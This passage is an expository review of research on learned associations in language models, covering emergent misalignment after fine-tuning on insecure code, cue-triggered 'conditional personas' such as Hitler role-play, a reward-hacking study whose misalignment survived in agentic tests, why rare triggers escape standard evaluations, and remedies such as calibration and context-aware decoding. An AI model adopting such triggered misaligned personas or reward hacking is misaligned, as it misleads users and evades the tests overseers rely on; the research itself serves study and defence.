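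The second method cancels the largest 8% of the changes that training made to the weights and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model still largely remembered the text and was no worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. Cancelling only 4% had a mild effect. The researchers found the method by accident while testing its opposite. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both the memory of the text and the priming. Either the largest or the smaller changes can therefore reproduce the text, but the priming depends mostly on the largest ones, for reasons the researchers can't yet explain.

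### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that its training examples never showed. Betley and others reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. They trained models on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

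Misaligned answers were more common when a prompt resembled the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of the answers OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 65% of its answers to prompts altered to evoke coding.

Researchers tested whether harmless training data removes the behaviour a model learns from insecure code. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" In the cued version, they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

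| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding format alone can't be responsible, because GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts.

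A topic can also act as a cue. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only those for fish dishes were harmful. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

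Stated intentions in the training data had a similar effect. After training on examples in which users asked for insecure code to teach a class, GPT-4.1 behaved normally on standard questions. When a similar note about teaching was added around the questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone didn't cause the misalignment. The rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

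Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The later training removed nearly all of the misaligned behaviour. Misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the coding format as with no cue, but their rate was only 0.41%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, such rates depend on a small set of questions, the language model that judges the answers, and the scores chosen as cut-offs. The type of question also matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), narrowly fine-tuned models generally gave more misaligned answers to prompts that a judge had rated in advance as more likely to elicit such answers. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without a cue avoids much of this problem.

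### How much co-occurrence explains

The simplest explanation is that the model learned which prompts go with which behaviour. In the mixed data, every insecure answer followed a coding request, so the format of the prompt perfectly predicted which kind of answer came next. A model trained to predict those answers should use the format as a cue. This would also explain why GPT-4o behaved normally without the cue even when 90% of its examples were insecure code, since the remaining 10% had taught it how to answer everything else.

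Some behaviour fits this explanation completely. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces odd habits of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1, to its published fine-tuning data. The model tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used formal words such as "elucidate". That word occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of the occurrences come from a single set of coding exercises.

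Another cue was LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one mathematics data set but only 0.07% of those in the others. In that data set, 65% of the answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run the library and sometimes invents its output. When the researchers added LaTeX commands to mathematics problems without changing what was asked, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

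These are correlations, but Murray and colleagues also tested one habit by changing the training data. In about 250 training examples, the user made a false claim about an invention, for instance by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrected it. Tülu 3, trained on these examples, also denied true claims in the same form, telling users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The researchers then trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Both changes made the false denials less common, so the original examples were a cause of the habit.

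A learned link need not stay with its cue, however. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to fill its answers with goblins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with this personality as without it:

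(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

During training, though, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it, and suggests that reusing the model's own answers as training data could have spread it further.

Co-occurrence in the fine-tuning data explains emergent misalignment less well. It can explain why a coding format leads to insecure code, and perhaps why the format makes misaligned answers more common. But the insecure-code examples contained no praise of Nazis and no medical advice, so co-occurrence can't have linked the format to these answers.

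### The persona explanation

Many researchers think that the examples of insecure code strengthen a character that the model had already learned from its original training text, so the model also acts like that character when the topic isn't code. Writers who would deceive a user about code are more likely than others to give cruel advice, and many villains in fiction do both.

Evidence for this comes from models' internal activity, which researchers can split into features, patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. They can then steer a model by strengthening or weakening one feature while it answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the features tested, steering with this one was the most effective at making the original model misaligned.

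Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, without harmful fine-tuning, made 62% misaligned. In a misaligned Llama model, strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's usual role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misaligned answers, so disturbing the model arbitrarily isn't enough. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely candidates worked.

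The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated the effective features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, which suggests that exposure to such text is not enough. Even after the researchers cleaned up the pages and paired them with suitable questions, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% for similar material based on random pages.

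The content of the pages therefore made a difference, but so did the form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. A web page about a villain describes someone else, whereas a harmful answer to a user's question shows the assistant itself behaving that way. The web pages were also a poor fit for models trained on conversations, which may be why they mostly made the answers incoherent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the conversational form from the effects of other peculiarities of model-written text.

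The persona explanation still depends on co-occurrence. A model can associate deception and cruelty with the same character only because they appear together in its original training text. The experiment with arithmetic sources described earlier showed a simple version of this, in which a model applied the habits of some sources to others that behaved alike. The persona explanation adds that a general trait links the behaviours, so one can bring out others that never appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

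But a persona alone wouldn't explain why the behaviour depends on a Python format or a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning shifts the model's behaviour in general and also teaches it separate tendencies, or "conditional personas", for particular contexts. Adding harmless data mostly removes the general shift. The persona would then appear in contexts that occurred alongside the behaviour in the fine-tuning data, and associations learned before fine-tuning would shape what it does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some support to the claim about when the persona appears. The more a test prompt's internal representation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. To test the whole account, researchers could measure whether the coding format activates a persona feature in a model that otherwise behaves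 normally.

Some cues seem to work through their wording rather than through what they tell the model to do. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that paired the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" with answers to personal questions as Hitler would give them. The instruction was meant to explain the odd answers, so that the model wouldn't adopt the character at other times. Most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. They also did so at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

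This is similar to how models answered "Copperton" whether or not the sentence contained "not". But the results varied widely. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the trained models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although they differed only in the random seed used for training. Models trained with a differently worded instruction reacted only to very similar prompts. It is therefore hard to predict which cues will work, even after reading the training data.

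### Why tests miss rare cues

A model that misbehaves only in response to a certain cue will pass a standard test if none of the test's prompts include that cue. Running the test more often doesn't help, because a hundred answers to each of eight questions still cover only eight prompts.

A larger random sample of prompts is better, but a rare cue can easily be missing from it. If a share f of all prompts contains the cue, the chance that a random sample of n prompts includes it at least once is

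1 − (1 − f)^n

Tülu 3 provides a realistic value for f. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training prompts taught it who had made it, yet this was enough for it to claim sometimes that other companies' models came from the same developer. Suppose that a cue is equally rare among the prompts from which a tester samples. Then f is 220/940,000, or 0.000234, and a test with 1,000 prompts has this chance of including the cue:

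1 − 0.999766^1000 ≈ 21%

About four in five such tests would not contain the cue. A tester would need about 12,800 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

The cue doesn't always set off the behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 7.1% of the cases with the cue, as GPT-4.1 did after the note about teaching, the chance that the 1,000 prompts produce even one bad answer falls to about 1.6%. In a million conversations with the same mix of prompts, the cue would appear about 234 times and cause about 17 bad answers.

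Other cues may be common in some kinds of use and absent from others, so a test can miss them if it covers the wrong kind. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training at Anthropic. After later safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

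Testers can also search for cues deliberately. Murray and colleagues built a program that writes prompts from combinations of features, such as "technical content" or "restricts the response format". A judge scores the replies for a particular fault, and the program then favours the features of the prompts that got the worst replies. In a search for unjustified contradictions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied to "Is 5+8=13?" that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Of the program's final 75 prompts, 52% produced an unjustified contradiction from Haiku, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

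These percentages show that the program can find faults that a random sample would probably miss. They don't measure how often users meet the fault, because the program deliberately collects bad cases. The program can only search for a fault that someone has described in advance. It also took its list of features from Tülu 3's training prompts, so it is less likely to find a cue that none of those features describes.

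## Ways to weaken unwanted associations

Developers and users can act against an unwanted association at four points, each of which requires a different kind of access to the model.

| Where | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | How a program compares a set of listed answers | The probabilities of those answers |
| Decoding | How the program picks each next token | The logits at every step |
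| Prompting | The text the model reads | Ordinary use |
| Training | The weights | The weights, and computers to train them |

Each of these remedies cancels every influence of a certain kind, such as anything that makes an answer likely regardless of the question, so it may remove useful associations along with misleading ones.

### Scoring: removing an answer's head start

A program can use a model to choose among listed answers by comparing their probabilities, but some answers start with a higher probability than others. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally common topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics whose names are common on the web. It also favoured answers that appeared often, or last, among the prompt's worked examples.

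Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the head start by putting a neutral text such as "N/A" in place of the real input:

calibrated score = P(answer | prompt with the real input) / P(answer | prompt with the neutral input)

In one case, the prompt contained a negative and a positive film review as examples. GPT-3 then rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, although it should have been undecided. Suppose that it rates a real review as 55% positive:

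| Answer | With the review | With "N/A" | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 55% | 61.8% | 0.89 |
| Negative | 45% | 38.2% | 1.18 |

Without calibration the program chooses "positive", and with it "negative". The review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review at all.

Calibration helps more when the model starts out more biased toward certain answers. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, accuracy was already 93.6% and rose only to 94.3%.

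The choice of neutral text also affects accuracy. In one test, calibrating with "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while calibrating with "the man" raised it to 79.4%. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where "N/A" isn't neutral. If the task is to judge whether an answer follows from a question, and both are "N/A", the model leans towards yes because the two match.

Batch calibration instead estimates the head start from the model's average prediction over many real inputs. But if the inputs are reviews and 80% of them really are positive, the average reflects this, and the correction removes a partly justified preference. Neither method can correct for a misleading word inside the question, because both remove only what is common to all questions. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) compared calibration methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion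 weights. The choice of method mattered much more on some tasks than on others.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, were concerned with answers that lose probability to their own synonyms. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and leave the correct option behind "puddle". Their score is a form of PMI:

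score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral opening)

The neutral opening is a short phrase that fits the task, such as "because". Unlike contextual calibration, the method suits tests whose answers change from question to question. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model with this score and two common alternatives.

| Test | Probability | Average log-probability per token | PMI |
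|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI can do worse when it cancels useful clues. Holtzman and colleagues found that correct answers in ARC-Easy, a test of school science, are often stock phrases, such as a standard explanation of how clouds form. Their familiarity is a useful clue, which PMI cancels. In HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, many wrong endings are strange even without the passage, and PMI cancels that clue too.

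The evidence that competition between synonyms causes the problem is mixed. Holtzman and colleagues removed this competition by reversing questions about cause and effect so that the model always scored the same sentence. Scoring by plain probability should then have become more accurate, but the largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI also did little to reduce prompt sensitivity. Across 15 wordings of a film-review task, it raised that model's average accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8% but reduced the standard deviation only from 15.7 to 14.0 points.

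Recent results show the same weakness on ARC-Easy. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, a model with a billion weights scored 71.6% with plain probability and 61.2% with PMI. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but adjusts for length on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The choice of scoring rule can decide the result. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three rules gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, and the researchers used PMI because they had committed to it in advance.

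PMI can also discard information that matters outside benchmarks. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) uses a similar score to rank diagnoses, so that a disease doesn't rank highly just because its name is common. But some names are common because many patients have the disease, and a doctor would rightly consider how common a disease is.

### Decoding: strengthening the context

Scoring methods only help a program choose from a list. When a model writes freely, a decoding method can change the logits at each step. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won, which was correct before 2022.

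Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and combines the results:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

The setting α controls the strength, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. The same formula can be written as

adjusted logit = logit without context + (1 + α) × (logit with context − logit without context)

The last bracket is the context's total effect on that token's logit. For a distracting token, this effect is also the measure of contextual entrainment. The method therefore multiplies both useful and useless effects by 1 + α. The invented logits below show an example of each, with α set to 1. In the second example, the context is just the word "Asia", placed before "Greece is located on the continent of".

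| Context | Token | Without context | With context | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup document | Two | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| | Three | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The word "Asia" | Europe | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | Asia | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |

The document had made "Three" more likely, but not enough to change the model's answer, and the adjustment makes "Three" the answer. The stray word had also made "Asia" more likely without changing the model's answer, which was correct, and the adjustment makes the model wrongly answer "Asia".

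Shi and colleagues note that a context has no effect under their method if it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This would protect against irrelevant text if such text left predictions unchanged, but even a random word in the context raises its own logit.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions with a supporting document. They also asked the same questions after replacing the answer in the document with a random name, and counted that name as correct. In another test, they asked for altered proverbs, such as a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early". To write this, a model has to avoid completing a very strong collocation.

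| Test | LLaMA 30B, ordinary → adjusted | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 23.8% → 34.0% | 85.5% → 82.5% |
| Altered documents | 9.6% → 37.7% | 73.0% → 77.1% |
| Altered proverbs | 25.8% → 50.6% | 82.0% → 88.7% |

The base model LLaMA improved greatly. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 had less to gain and did slightly worse with the original documents. Current chat models may have even less to gain, since four of the five that Jeripity Venkata tested already adopted a false sentence from the prompt almost always.

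These tests couldn't reveal the harm from irrelevant text, because the context always contained what the model needed. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) argues that a program has no advance information about whether the context or the stored knowledge is more reliable. It proposes adjusting the balance between them at each token according to signs of conflict. However, a conflict doesn't show which of the two is right.

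Estimates of the extra computation differ. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, estimates that it takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) counts the document only once, because the second run leaves it out. By that count, a 1,000-token document with 100 tokens of question and answer requires processing 1,200 tokens instead of 1,100.

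Other methods are more selective. One counters knowledge overshadowing by masking a single word of the prompt rather than the whole context. Another switches off attention heads involved in copying, but this requires access to the model's internals.

### Prompting: deleting, ignoring and averaging

The simplest remedy is to delete the irrelevant text. Every experiment with a control prompt in effect tests this. In Liu and Chu's study, for example, models answered more accurately when no true but unhelpful statement came before the question.

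It is hard to know what is irrelevant. The students' programming prompts described earlier succeeded much less often when they lacked a necessary fact, so removing too much from a prompt may do more harm than leaving in an irrelevant sentence.

Telling a model to ignore the text is less drastic, but the effect varies by model. In Jeripity Venkata's test, telling models to use their own knowledge stopped GPT-5.5 from adopting most false answers but had much less effect on DeepSeek V3. This instruction would be harmful if the text were correct and the model's knowledge were out of date.

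Instructions seem to work less well against the associations of a single word. Holtzman and West told models to keep a word secret, but most of the models still wrote stories that gave it away. This may be because a model can reject a false statement as a whole, while a word's associations affect many small choices, even in sentences that never mention the word. An instruction to ignore something also has to name or describe it, which puts it in the prompt again.

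Averaging over paraphrases reduces the influence of any one wording without changing the content. A program runs the model on several wordings of the same question and averages the probabilities of each answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one gets 70%, 45% and 60% with three wordings. The second wording alone would give the wrong answer, but the average is 58%, which gives the correct one. If the effects of different wordings are independent and equally variable, averaging k of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of k, so nine paraphrases would cut it to a third.

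Averaging across wordings doesn't depend on finding a single best one, which is useful because Sadrieh found that the best wording differs from question to question. Sadrieh describes a 2022 method by Arora and others, *Ask Me Anything*, that combines answers to several imperfect prompts and can do better than one carefully tuned prompt. Averaging also treats each input separately, as *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) points out, whereas batch calibration needs a collection of inputs.

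However, every paraphrase requires another run of the model, and averaging can't remove an association that all the paraphrases share. If each version says that a man likes koalas, the average will still lean towards eucalyptus. Averaging can also make a model consistently wrong, since a question that it answers correctly with only one wording in five will usually be answered incorrectly.

### Training: making the model less sensitive to wording

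The aim of training is to make the model itself less sensitive to wording, so that nobody has to correct each prompt. The usual approach is to train on several wordings of every task. Sadrieh compared versions of this approach on four base models, training on 48 data sets and testing on 11 others, which covered kinds of tasks absent from the training data. Each data set came with several human-written templates, and Sadrieh removed the faulty ones by hand.

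The thesis starts from the observation that different wordings of the same example push the weights in different directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57.2% of the weights. With five wordings and random directions, this would happen for about 94% of the weights, so the wordings mostly pushed the same way. Averaging their gradients reduced the gradients' size by 19.7%.

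Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each wording and combines them in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values to find whether the push is mainly up or down.
3. Average only the values that push in that direction.

If three wordings produce gradients of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 for the same weight, the sum is positive, so the method ignores the negative value and averages the other two to get 0.45. An ordinary average would give 0.17. A second version, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest ones and scales up the rest, with similar results.

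The baselines included training on one wording, and on several wordings in shuffled order. Sadrieh scored each answer by its overlap with the reference answer, and measured sensitivity by how much the score for one question varied between wordings:

variance = average over wordings of (score − average score for the question)²

If a model is completely right with half the wordings and completely wrong with the others, the variance is 0.25. Each cell below gives the average overlap score out of 100, then the average variance. The overlap score covers every question, but the variance leaves out those a model never answered acceptably.

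| Model | One wording | Several, shuffled | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.2 / 0.114 | 50.0 / 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.1 / 0.133 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 54.1 / 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 / 0.036 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 64.3 / 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 / 0.033 | 59.9 / 0.033 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

Compared with shuffled wordings, Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% and 55% in the two small models but lowered their scores by 2.2 and 0.7 points. In the larger models, it reduced the variance little or not at all and lowered scores by 1.5 and 4.9 points. Sadrieh trained all the weights of the small models but only a small set of added weights in the larger ones, and suggests that the method doesn't suit training only added weights. Since model size and training method changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Sadrieh also advises caution about Qwen3 8B,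 whose output layer stayed fixed during training.

The improvement in the small models nearly disappears when Sadrieh compares the probabilities of the listed answers instead of scoring the generated text. Measured this way, Prompt-TIES had a variance only 8% lower than shuffled training for Llama 3.2 1B and 2% lower for Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that this kind of scoring hides sensitivity, partly because capable models soon approach the maximum score. But both small models averaged below 50%, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Prompt-TIES may have made the written answers steadier without making the models' ranking of the options steadier.

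Lower variance doesn't always mean better answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the shuffled Llama 3.2 1B had varied most. Prompt-TIES made the answers to four of them identical across all wordings, but one of those four answers was wrong. Prompt-TIES also did little for wordings that were bad in general. With the worst wording of each test, Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 30.4 after Prompt-TIES, compared with 30.9 after shuffled training.

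Two more elaborate baselines were unreliable. One, PPCL, penalises a model for giving different predictions after different wordings. It had the lowest variance of any method for Llama 3.1 8B but the highest for both Qwen models. The other, CoIN, trains a model to represent equivalent prompts similarly. The original version compares representations at the end of the answer, and Sadrieh also tried comparing them at the end of the prompt. The representations became more similar, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.4 points for Qwen3 0.6B, and variance did not fall. This counts against the idea that making a model represent equivalent prompts more similarly is enough to make its answers consistent.

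Prompt-TIES needs more memory than ordinary training because it keeps a gradient for every wording. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) provides a further comparison of training methods, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same project.

Training on paraphrases is appropriate only when the differences between them don't matter. If the set included "Did the new law reduce crime?" and "Why did the new law reduce crime?", the model would learn to overlook the second question's assumption that the law reduced crime, which it should question. Like averaging, this training also doesn't change associations that all the wordings share. To change those, developers have to change what the model learns about the content. Stating facts indirectly helped models use them in new questions, and introducing a surprising keyword with related words reduced how much the keyword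 spread to other answers. But removing the most strongly associated facts from fine-tuning data did not make models rely less on co-occurrence.
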